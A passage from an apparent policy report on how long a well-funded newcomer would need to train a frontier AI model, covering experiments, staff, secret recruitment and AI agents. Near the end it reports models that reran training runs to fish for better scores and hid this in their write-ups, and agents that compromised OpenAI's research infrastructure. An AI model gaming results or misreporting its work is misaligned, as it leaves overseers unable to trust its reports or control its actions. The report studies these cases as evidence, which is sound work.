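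A builder can forecast the loss correctly and still not know how useful the model will be. In Delphi's runs below about 10^21 FLOP, scores on tests such as writing code stayed near chance while the probability the models gave to correct answers rose steadily. Marin therefore predicted those probabilities first, then used results from other models to convert them into test scores.

### Trial runs and unpleasant surprises

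Some problems appear only in larger models. When Marin scaled up an existing recipe to a model with 32 billion weights, training produced many more loss spikes (sudden jumps in the model's error) than it had with 8 billion. Trials with 70 billion weights had also produced fewer spikes, so the number did not simply rise with size.

DeepSeek had similar trouble with V4. Returning to an earlier checkpoint got training going again, but the spikes came back. The engineers found that the spikes always coincided with extreme values in the layers that contain the experts, and that the way the model assigned tokens to experts seemed to make them worse. They found two remedies. One was to cap the extreme values. The other was to choose experts using a slightly older copy of the weights. This slowed training by about 20%, so the software switched it on only after a spike. DeepSeek admits it doesn't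 fully understand why either works. Another builder can copy both but cannot be sure they will work on a model of a different design.

Developers use trial runs, sometimes called derisking runs, to find such problems before they commit most of their chips. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, said in a podcast quoted by Transformer that "you want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing" before making the big bet. A trial the size of GPT-4's training run would use about 2% of GPT-6 Astra's compute and take a week on 100,000 H100s. If it revealed a serious fault, the developer would have lost a week instead of most of a year.

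### The split between experiments and final runs

Denain and Wu of Epoch AI estimated the share of research computing budgets that went to final runs at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. The last two columns of the table apply each company's ratio to a final run the size of Grok 4's.

| Company | Research computing budget | Share spent on final runs | Time for everything else on 100,000 H100s | On 500,000 H100s |
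|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 4.3 years | 315 days |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 3.3 years | 238 days |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 1.6 years | 114 days |

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their budgets when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each final training run by calculating the chip-hours it needed and multiplying by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. They included models released up to three months after the spending period, since companies pay for research before they release the results.

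The shares are rough. About a third of MiniMax's revenue came from its Hailuo video models, whose training costs are especially uncertain, and leaving them out of the final runs would cut MiniMax's share to about 12%. OpenAI's budget comes from documents it showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. Epoch AI also guessed that OpenAI was spreading the cost of some research computing over two years. The largest final run in the total is GPT-4.5's, which Epoch AI thinks used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Multiplying all the low estimates gives a cost of $130 million, and all the high ones $1.2 billion.

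If a 167-day run is a tenth of the total, repeating everything else on the same cluster would take more than four years. A builder who wants one model should need much less time, because OpenAI's budget also covered a video model, several chatbots, unreleased models and research for later models. It also covered many ideas that failed, which a builder who knows what worked can skip.

The figures also measure spending rather than FLOP. Researchers keep chips less busy during experiments than during a final run, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between tests. The experiments therefore used less than nine times as much computation as the final runs. A builder that wasted less chip time than OpenAI could repeat them faster. The estimate leaves out what OpenAI learned from experiments before 2024, but much of that is now public.

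Most failed runs probably use little compute. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) analysed the computing logs behind Moshi, a speech model. Its 1,472 failed runs took about a tenth of the development compute, and only four used more than a year of one chip's time. Just 80 tests, each changing one part of the recipe, took another tenth.

Choosing a training recipe takes time largely because developers have to run experiments on chips. Five times as many chips would do the same experiments in about a fifth of the time. Estimates of warning time should therefore base the time allowed for research on the size of the cluster instead of adding a fixed number of months.

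### How much a follower can skip

A follower can start from several published recipes. Marin provides the code and data sources for Delphi, and the Allen Institute for AI describes the data behind Olmo 3 in detail. DeepSeek's V4 report covers a much larger run, but it lists only broad categories of data, such as maths, code, web pages and long documents, without giving the sources or each category's share.

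*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 measures of openness and found that training data and training compute were among the subjects they disclosed least about. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, though changes to the measures and the list of companies may explain some of the drop. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30. Anyone can download many of their models, but the files show a model's architecture without the text it was trained on.

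The other gap is size. V4-Pro uses 49 billion weights per token, so pretraining took about 9.7×10^24 FLOP, which 100,000 H100s could do in just over three days. GPT-6 Astra used about 100 times as much compute. A builder could copy V4-Pro's recipe almost exactly and get a good model quickly, but DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was three to six months behind the best models in reasoning at its release. To catch up, the builder would have to scale up the recipe or improve it, and either would take new experiments.

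Developers can sometimes copy a new method without a published recipe. OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, and several competitors released their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4×10^24 FLOP to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. It also repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement. These companies already had strong base models, clusters and experienced staff, so they only had to add one stage to a working recipe. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the true lag was longer than the time between the announcement and the competitors' releases.

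AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a better test of whether a system can be copied from limited information. A small academic team nearly reproduced it in seven months, knowing only the broad outline of its design. The team's model, RoseTTAFold, scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Training took four weeks on 64 chips, which is tiny by the standards of language models, so the team could repeat it. A builder whose final run takes 167 days cannot learn by trial and error in the same way.

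Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for having a tenth of a competitor's compute. A follower who understood a new method on the day of its release would still have to train a model, perhaps for three months, while the leader made further progress. Followers also need time to find out which reported ideas work, and MiniMax and Z.ai still use most of their research compute for things other than final training runs. The leaders can copy too, especially from open models, and researchers move between companies in both directions. Some improvements, such as the design that nearly all language models now use, save a larger share of compute in larger runs.

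These are good reasons to think that a poorer company will struggle to overtake a richer one. They matter less to a state that wants to reach a fixed level of ability. It can wait for others to show which ideas work and then use those, although it will still need to check that they work on its own chips and data.

### When the larger run loses

OpenAI's models show how much a recipe can matter. In February 2025 it released GPT-4.5, after what was probably its largest training run to date, and many people found the model disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. In August OpenAI released GPT-5, which probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 and was better at many useful tasks, including programming and search.

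The main difference was post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that most developers had been using about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training would perform as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older kind of post-training. The saving depends on the task.

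OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments and more practice problems, and larger models work through those problems more slowly. Competitors were releasing better programming models, so OpenAI chose a smaller model for GPT-5 that it could finish sooner. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 still probably took more compute in total than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, because OpenAI's research computing budget was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

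A wider comparison of models gives more weight to compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They attributed 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to training compute, including 88% for GPT-4.5, the highest-scoring model in their data.

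They also found large differences in method. Among smaller models, some developers got up to 61 times as much from their compute as others. Even within one company, the efficiency of two models could differ more than 40-fold. Some of this probably reflects distillation, in which a model is trained on a stronger model's outputs, because the stronger model's compute isn't counted in the new model's total.

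The findings are compatible because compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold over the period, which outweighed most differences in method. Two builders with 100,000 chips each have the same compute, so the better recipe could determine which gets the better model. Mertens and colleagues estimate that methods shared across the industry improved 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024. By that estimate, a builder using the older methods would have needed 1,250 days to match what the newer methods could do in 167 days.

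### How much time the experiments add

A company that has recently trained a frontier model could start another run of the same size within weeks. Delphi gives a rough minimum for how long a newcomer would need to prepare. Its 81 small runs together used at most a quarter as much compute as its largest run, and its six intermediate runs together used about a third as much. In the same proportions, preparing for a 167-day run would take up to 96 days on the same cluster.

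Delphi covered only pretraining and used a single recipe. A newcomer would also have to experiment with post-training, and some of its ideas would fail. With 100,000 H100s and a good published recipe to start from, six to twelve months of experiments seems realistic. With 500,000 it might take two to four months. The speedup is less than fivefold because people would still need as long to interpret the results. The builder can do the smallest experiments on rented chips while technicians are still testing the cluster.

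Experiments can also shorten the whole job. Matching GPT-6 Astra's compute would take a 334-day run. If the builder first spent 96 days on tests that doubled the run's efficiency, the run would take 167 days, and the whole job would take 263.

A builder could lawfully prepare and test most of its recipe before an agreement broke down, unless the agreement also limited total computing for research. The small runs of 3×10^24 FLOP and a trial run the size of GPT-4's are both well below a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run. The builder would then have little to do before the final run except check that the recipe still worked at full size.

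## Experienced staff

A newcomer also has to hire the people who will run the cluster, prepare the data and test the recipe. A frontier model probably needs 150 to 300 researchers and engineers, of whom 30 to 50 should have worked on very large training runs. People with that experience are scarce, and a secret project would struggle to recruit them without anyone finding out. A rich company or state can find the rest of the staff fairly easily.

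### How many people a model needs

Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of GPT-4.5's pretraining at OpenAI, gave one of the lowest estimates. According to Okemwa's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*, Paino thought rebuilding GPT-4 would take only five to ten people. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o, a model of similar ability, with a much smaller team by reusing work from the GPT-4.5 project. GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people and "almost all of OpenAI's effort", as one of its engineers said in a podcast quoted in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*.

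Post-training has a similar gap. Nathan Lambert described a mid-sized project, Tülu 3, in Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*. More than 20 people at the Allen Institute for AI worked on it from mid-July to 21 November 2024, starting from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 models. They evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints. At least 80% of the experiments used the smallest model, with 8 billion weights, and each took less than a day. Lambert thinks two to four engineers could now apply the same methods, because pushing the frontier takes about ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work.

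The project used 100 to 600 GPUs at a time. A cluster of 100,000 could do the same computing in less than a day. Lambert calls computing power the main bottleneck, so more chips would have helped, but he thinks most of the staff's hours went into preparing data. Starting up and managing the release also took time.

The big companies employ far more people than one model needs. The firm Zeki Data counted 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies in August 2026, or about 2,100 each (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Many of them work on products, other models or long-term research. Lambert found that the core language-model teams stay small as companies grow. Companies can easily add people who collect data or write tests, but only a few people can usefully share the final decisions about architecture and data.

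The table gives rough estimates for a newcomer that wants to build one frontier model and starts from free software and published recipes. It leaves out data-centre technicians and the contractors who write practice tasks.

| Work | People | Of whom experienced with very large runs |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, settings and final data mix | 10–20 | 5–10 |
| Cluster, kernels and training software | 40–80 | 10–15 |
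| Collecting and cleaning data | 30–60 | 3–5 |
| Post-training, including environments | 50–100 | 10–15 |
| Testing the model | 20–40 | 2–5 |
| Total | 150–300 | 30–50 |

### What experienced people know

The engineers who trained GPT-4.5 have publicly described their work, which illustrates what experienced staff do. They started the project about two years before the release and spent about a year preparing for the training run, including several large trial runs. They still launched it with unsolved problems. Hardware failed often in the early weeks, and training was so slow that at one point they estimated it would take about two years to finish. The team kept fixing problems during the run until the estimate became acceptable.

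Much of the daily work was watching loss curves, which plot the model's error during training. A healthy curve falls steeply at first and then more slowly, with small random jumps. It is hard to tell which jumps matter. In his notes on the run, *GPT-4.5*, Glenn Lockwood quotes an engineer who said that things looked really bad and then turned out fine "probably about half the time". Another engineer compared the job to "reading tea leaves".

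If a team stopped a 167-day run for a day every week to investigate a worrying jump, the run would take more than three weeks longer, and about half of that time would be wasted. But ignoring a real fault, such as silent data corruption, can set the run back by weeks.

When the loss jumps, engineers also have to work out whether the cause is a faulty chip or a bad setting. One test is to go back to a checkpoint and repeat the same steps on different servers. If the jump disappears, the hardware is the likely cause; otherwise, the data, settings or code are more likely. OpenAI built a set of tools to distinguish hardware faults, corrupted numbers and software bugs, and a newcomer would have to build its own.

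One of the worst bugs in the GPT-4.5 run produced symptoms that looked like several separate faults. When the engineers voted on the most likely cause, the right answer got the fewest votes. It was a mistake in the sum function of PyTorch, a free software package that many AI developers use. OpenAI used its own kernels for most operations and PyTorch for a few minor ones, and its run happened to trigger a rarely used part of the code. The resulting crash came only once every hundred or every thousand steps, so it would have been easy to ignore. An engineer eventually found the faulty line by reading through the code, and correcting it removed all the symptoms.

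The team's experience kept the engineers from dismissing a rare crash, although it didn't help them guess the cause. Someone can learn to take rare crashes seriously more easily from a colleague than from a paper. Public logs help a little, such as the on-call logs Meta published for its OPT-175B model. Lockwood notes that they describe a similar routine of watching the curves.

### Pay and job changes

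Very few people have led a large pretraining run. A headhunter quoted in 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* puts the number in China at about 200. ByteDance's list of core researchers to recruit in 2024 had a few hundred names. A newcomer that needed five to ten people to make the main pretraining decisions would need about 2.5% to 5% of the 200 people in China who have led such a run.

Ordinary AI researchers at large Chinese companies now earn 2 to 3 million yuan a year (roughly $300,000 to $400,000), about twice as much as a year earlier. At each large company, 10 to 20 people earn more than 10 million yuan ($1.4 million), and a handful earn more than 100 million. Pay at DeepSeek seems to be lower. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers there earn $100,000 to $200,000, compared with about $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic.

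These salaries are small next to the cost of computing. At $2 an hour per chip, 100,000 H100s cost $4.8 million a day, so an engineer paid $1.4 million a year saves that much by preventing seven hours of wasted training.

The largest offers came from Meta in 2025. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports packages worth up to $300 million over four years. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that Meta hired at least 16 researchers and engineers from other companies, including ten from OpenAI, but did not offer $300 million to any of those ten. A Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus, a figure that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had helped to spread.

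High pay doesn't always keep people. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026) cites figures from the data service People in AI showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in twelve months and lost 785. Zeki, which counts a wider group of jobs, found that in 2025 Meta hired three people for each one who left. Both sets of figures rely on public information such as LinkedIn profiles, so the exact numbers are doubtful.

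American companies have few ways to stop staff from leaving. California, where many of them are based, does not enforce most contracts that forbid staff from joining a competitor. Employers use money to keep staff instead. Meta's stock grants may take more than four years to pay out, and anyone who leaves earlier can lose the rest. Some contracts also require staff who leave to repay part of a signing bonus.

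A company can also hire a whole team. Microsoft paid the start-up Inflection $650 million, mostly for a licence to its technology, and hired nearly all its staff. 宁 counts at least six such deals since 2024, worth more than $40 billion in total, including about $35 billion for the deals with the chip designer Groq and the data company Scale AI. The buyers avoided the usual merger review, and the US Federal Trade Commission began examining such deals in January 2026.

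### Moves between the United States and China

Researchers move both ways between China and America. ByteDance's founder spent eight months persuading Yonghui Wu, a research vice-president at Google DeepMind, to lead its AI team. Tencent has hired Yao Shunyu and Tian Yonglong from Silicon Valley. Headhunters tell OpenAI researchers that they are among several hundred top researchers there but could run a division in China. But Epoch AI says the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

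China has made it harder for its AI experts to leave. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. Some had to hand their passports to their employers, a practice that began at DeepSeek, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*.

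New national rules that took effect on 15 September let China's government stop citizens from leaving if they break rules on technology imports and exports and endanger the country's "industrial or technological security" (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Two weeks later, InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission, even for short trips. The measures are not a complete ban, and 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, says it is unclear whether they cover the families of all restricted staff.

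The restrictions help China keep the experts it has, but may cause it to lose some future ones. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious researchers might now go abroad early in their careers, before the rules apply to them. Chinese researchers already in the United States also have a new reason not to return.

### Can a few dozen people do it?

Some people in the industry think that a few dozen experts are enough and that a rich builder can hire them within months. Paino's estimate supports this view, as does his colleague Daniel Selsam's remark that knowing something is possible is "a huge cheat code". Chinese companies openly treat hiring as a way to buy recipes. Zhou Chang, for example, moved from Alibaba to ByteDance in 2024, and the report in 华尔街见闻 credits his arrival with rapid progress on models that handle images and video. Some candidates reveal their employer's methods as early as the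 job interview.

Others think the skill belongs mostly to organisations. Paino's five to ten people would be working at OpenAI, with its software, data and trial results, which they could not legally take to a new employer. Zhou also joined a company that already had large clusters and a research team. Microsoft's paper *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) attributes progress to a whole system for improving models, which it calls a "hill-climbing machine", and gives less weight to any single model.

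Lambert explains that an organisation can waste good staff when managers overrule experiments, teams insist on getting their own work into the final model, or people keep useful information to themselves. A company may then do plenty of good research but fail to combine it into a strong model. ByteDance has tried to depend less on individuals by keeping two teams with similar skills in its most important research areas. It needed this protection because its AI division lost nearly 70 key technical staff in a year.

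Nearly three quarters of Anthropic's researchers had joined within the previous twelve months, and their median time at the company was 0.8 years. New people can evidently become useful quickly, but they had an average of 12 to 16 years' experience and joined a company that already knew how to train frontier models.

The time needed to build an experienced team depends mostly on the target. A few dozen experienced people could probably lead a team that repeats published methods or passes a fixed treaty threshold. Hiring them openly might take three to six months, and they would need another three to six months to build their tools and learn to work together. Matching the newest models would take longer, because the team would also have to improve on the published recipes. Even OpenAI's experienced team prepared for a year before the GPT-4.5 run. A newcomer would probably need a year or more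 between its first important hires and the start of a frontier run. Hiring an entire existing team could save several months, since its members already know how to work together.

Some recruitment time overlaps with other work, so hiring may cause no extra delay if the cluster still needs months of testing. But if the chips are already running, they may do little useful work until the first experienced staff arrive.

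### Recruiting for a secret project

A secret project has to find the same people without advertising. Their names are easy enough to find in the author lists of research papers, contributor lists on the code-sharing site GitHub and personal web pages, which headhunters already use. Foreign intelligence agencies can use the same sources to see who has stopped publishing or changed jobs.

Forty people are 0.2% of the 20,900 that Zeki tracks, so their departure would hardly show in the totals. Famous researchers are easier to follow. When Lilian Weng left the start-up Thinking Machines in July 2026, reports that she was joining OpenAI appeared within 48 hours, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). A careful recruiter would look for capable engineers who are little known outside their companies. Companies also publish less now, so it is less suspicious when a researcher stops publishing.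 Google DeepMind, for example, has introduced a six-month delay for some sensitive papers.

Approaching candidates risks exposing the project. Suppose a project has to approach 100 people to hire 40, and each has a 2% chance of telling a journalist or a government. The chance that nobody talks is 0.98^100, or about 13%. The recruiter could lower the risk by describing the job as ordinary commercial work and telling only a few people about the secret run.

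But that would slow the work. Lambert advises training teams to share information freely and, if they are small enough, to work in one room. A secret project would have to tell each person as little as possible. An engineer who knew only about the kernels might never connect a rare crash with a strange jump in the loss.

A state that has a frontier company can avoid most of these problems by moving an existing team to the secret project. The team keeps its tools and working habits, and could begin within weeks. Travel controls like China's would make it harder for members to defect or talk to foreigners, although sudden restrictions on a particular group would be a warning sign. A state without such a company would have to recruit abroad. Assembling a team would probably take a year or more, with a high risk that someone reveals the project before training begins.

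## Can AI models stand in for experienced staff?

A builder that cannot hire enough experienced people can use AI agents for some of the work. An agent is an AI model connected to software tools so it can write code, run it, read the results and choose the next step. Agents would probably save a newcomer with Nvidia chips one or two months, and a newcomer with less familiar chips perhaps twice that. Experienced staff at the leading companies work much faster with agents, but nobody has shown that a team without such staff could use them to train a frontier model.

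### Repairs and porting

Agents can't refit a loose cable, which someone had to do in about a quarter of Imbue's new servers. Agents are more useful once the machines are running. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's researchers find agents especially good at troubleshooting research infrastructure. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

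OpenAI's later figures, reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), vary widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without human help in an estimated 79% of jobs monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of jobs writing the code that runs finished models. Reinforcement learning depends on similar code to generate attempts, though a newcomer can start with a free program such as SGLang. Even in monitoring, about one job in five needed a person or failed, and those were probably the harder ones.

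*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the best-known large rewrite by agents, which moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The job covered about 535,000 lines of code and took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. But that engineer had created Bun, had worked on it since 2021 and was using a model that Anthropic had not yet released.

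AI agents are well suited to translating a program because the old version shows what the new one should do. Training software can be checked in a similar way, since a calculation should give nearly the same answer on two makers' chips. But the new version also has to be fast, and some faults appear only on thousands of chips, where every test is expensive. The engineers who nearly tripled the speed of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training on Ascend chips used an agent for part of the work. They were specialists, though, and nobody has published how long they would have needed without it.

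### Data and experiments

*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance, provides the strongest evidence that agents can run a whole research project. In the study, four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 post-trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights. Each agent had eight GPUs, public datasets and starter code. The agents could not use a stronger model as a teacher, and people gave them no research advice.

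In 104 hours, four agents raised the model's average score on six tests from 15.9 to 67.3. On a second set of tests, which the researchers hid from the agents, the score rose from 9.2 to 48.2. Alibaba's own post-trained version scored 66.5 on the first set and 47.9 on the second. The whole project cost about $12,000. Lambert had estimated that two to four engineers could now repeat the post-training work behind Tülu 3, and the agents did a comparable job on a smaller model.

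The agents reached this result by combining known methods. They trained the model on public examples of reasoning, applied reinforcement learning, merged the weights of different versions and trained the model on its own outputs. Stronger models had written much of the public data, so the project benefited indirectly from distillation. All four agents built on the same dataset within the first hour and tried few alternatives. They caught examples with the wrong format, length or difficulty, but rarely checked whether the answers were correct. A newcomer that left its data entirely to agents could therefore train a large model on many wrong answers.

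Agents had done less well seven months earlier, in *PostTrainBench* (2026). Each had ten hours on one H100 to improve a small model's score on a particular test. The model developers' own versions averaged 51.1% and usually scored higher than the agents' versions. But GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised one of Google's Gemma models to 89% on a test of using software tools, compared with 67% for Google's version. The difference between the two studies overstates the agents' progress, because those in *Athanor* had about 330 times as much GPU time.

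Inventing a method is much harder for AI models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to find a new post-training technique that matched the gains from a recent human paper neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of those gains after allowing for its slower training, and Fable 5's achieved none. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training, including GPT-6 Astra, still fell short of its gains, which suggests that agents can also find it difficult to carry out a published idea.

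### Faster experts

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an attempt by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, to measure how much AI speeds up a leading company. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

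METR guesses that AI help accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, progress would still have been about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, so a shortage of researchers' time had probably been slowing progress.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is also hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

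Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), writing at METR, calculated that this implies more than twice the output per researcher, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old, but others at METR disagree.

These gains went to people who already knew the work and could correct the agents. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. OpenAI cautions that researchers may also have changed which tasks they assign. At October's rate, agents would finish a job needing five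 such tasks in a row without help only 2% of the time, assuming the outcomes were independent.

OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their agents, and the median answer was 40%. If the same held for a newcomer, agents could reduce the staff it needs from 150–300 people to 90–180. But the respondents were experts judging teams of experts, so the survey is poor evidence that a newcomer could do without the 30 to 50 most experienced people.

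Experienced staff are needed mainly for their judgement, where agents are still weak. The *Technical primer* published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026 says people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. In an earlier test, METR found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could rediscover four of the five main insights from an unpublished machine-learning project, but the model judged the quality of ideas poorly, tested them too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

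### Beginners with agents

There seems to be no published study of people without frontier experience using AI to help them train models. The closest is *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), in which participants, mostly engineering students, used language models to learn how such models work but did not train any. A better test would give two groups of good programmers the same small cluster and a month to train a model, and let only one group use AI agents.

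The *Athanor* project is only indirect evidence about beginners. ByteDance's engineers gave the agents no research advice, but they had built the system that ran the jobs, recovered from failures and scored the results. After earlier projects, they had read the agents' records and removed whatever slowed the agents down. The system is open, so a newcomer could reuse it, but adapting it to a model hundreds of times larger would need people who understand large clusters.

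Beginners might also believe a model's false reports. In Owen and Bye's experiment, both models repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced better scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Owen and Bye had to check every result. A team that had never seen this trick might base a 167-day run on a worthless improvement.

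Agents can also damage the project. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company temporarily shut down the service that provided computing environments for training and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. A newcomer would need security staff who could notice such a problem, and could lose more time than OpenAI did fixing it.

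### How much time agents could save

AI agents would save a larger share of experiment time for a builder with more chips. Recipe experiments would take an estimated six to twelve months on 100,000 H100s and two to four months on 500,000. These estimates imply that people's work takes one to two months on either cluster, and that chip time takes the other five to ten months on the smaller one. If agents doubled people's speed, they would save two to four weeks on either cluster, or about 8% of the total time on 100,000 chips and 25% on 500,000.

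The other savings in the table are rough guesses. Many of these jobs overlap, so a builder cannot add them up.

| Work | Time with little help from agents | Likely saving | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and repairing a new cluster | Several months | A few weeks | Physical repairs |
| Adapting free software for Nvidia chips | 1–3 months | 2–6 weeks | Tests on the full cluster |
| Learning to train on Ascend chips | 6–12 months | 2–4 months | Faults that appear only at scale |
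| Building specialised environments | 3–9 months | 1–3 months | Checking for loopholes and wrong answers |
| Recipe experiments on 100,000 H100s | 6–12 months | 2–4 weeks | Chip time |

### Leaders or followers

Agents might help followers more than leaders, because followers mostly need to repeat methods that already work. Models that anyone can rent or download now contain some of what experienced engineers know, so someone who has never trained a large model can ask an agent about a crash instead of finding a colleague who has seen a similar one.

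A well-funded newcomer can also afford plenty of this help. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices. A team of 200 at that rate would spend $480,000 a day, a tenth of the daily cost of renting 100,000 H100s.

But models learn mostly from public text, which probably leaves out the methods that leading companies keep secret. Anthropic said the redactions in METR's report were meant to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The leading companies can combine those secret methods with stronger models than they sell, as Sumner did with the unreleased version of Fable 5. Their use of agents is also growing very quickly. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures that growth by the list-price value of researchers' usage. After three more doublings, the team of 200 would need to spend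 $3.8 million a day to keep up, nearly as much as the rent on its chips.

Newcomers can suddenly lose access to rented models. Gergely recalls in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that American export controls once made Fable unavailable. According to Lawfare, Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June 2026 and restored them on 1 July. A state that had just broken an international agreement might never regain access.

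Such a state could still run models it had already downloaded. Small ones may be of little use for this work. *AutoTrainess* (2026) reports poor results when Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a downloadable model with 35 billion weights, acted as the agent in training experiments. The largest downloadable models are more capable, though some months behind the best private ones. Running many copies of them would take chips away from experiments.

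Any time that agents save lets a builder reach a fixed treaty threshold sooner, which gives other countries less warning. But a builder chasing the frontier may lose ground, because agents can also speed up the leaders. Suppose the builder needs 18 months without agents and 16 with them. At Anthropic's earlier pace, the frontier would advance by 18 months' worth of progress while the builder worked without agents. With agents, the frontier would advance by about 30 months' worth if the leaders became 1.9 times as fast, or about 22 at METR's lower figure of 1.4.

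Agents could make a secret project easier to hide. If they cut the number of experienced recruits it needs from 40 to 24, the project might have to approach 60 people instead of 100. If each person approached had a 2% chance of exposing the project, the chance that nobody would expose it would rise from 13% to 30%. But the project would have to use downloaded models, because a company that rents out its models can examine the requests, as Anthropic did with those from Chinese companies copying Claude.

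## How long well-funded newcomers have taken

We can check the estimates so far against the histories of companies that have tried to catch up with the leading AI developers. The clearest successes took 16 to 19 months from assembling a team to releasing a model close to the best. One of them, xAI, released its model only five and a half months after its large cluster started up, but its team had already spent over a year training models on other chips.

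In the table, "near the frontier" means within a few months of the best public models, which is partly a matter of judgement.

| Company | Team assembled | Large cluster | First model | Near the frontier | Time from team to frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | July 2023 | September 2024 | November 2023 | February 2025 | 19 months |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | By the end of 2022 | November 2023 | January 2025 | 18 months |
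| Meta's new laboratory | June 2025 | Already had one | April 2026 | October 2026 | 16 months |
| Mistral | April 2023 | Rented | September 2023 | July 2024, arguably | 15 months |
| Microsoft AI | March 2024 | Already had one | August 2025 | Not clearly | – |
| Reflection | 2024 | Rented | October 2026 | Not yet | – |

### xAI

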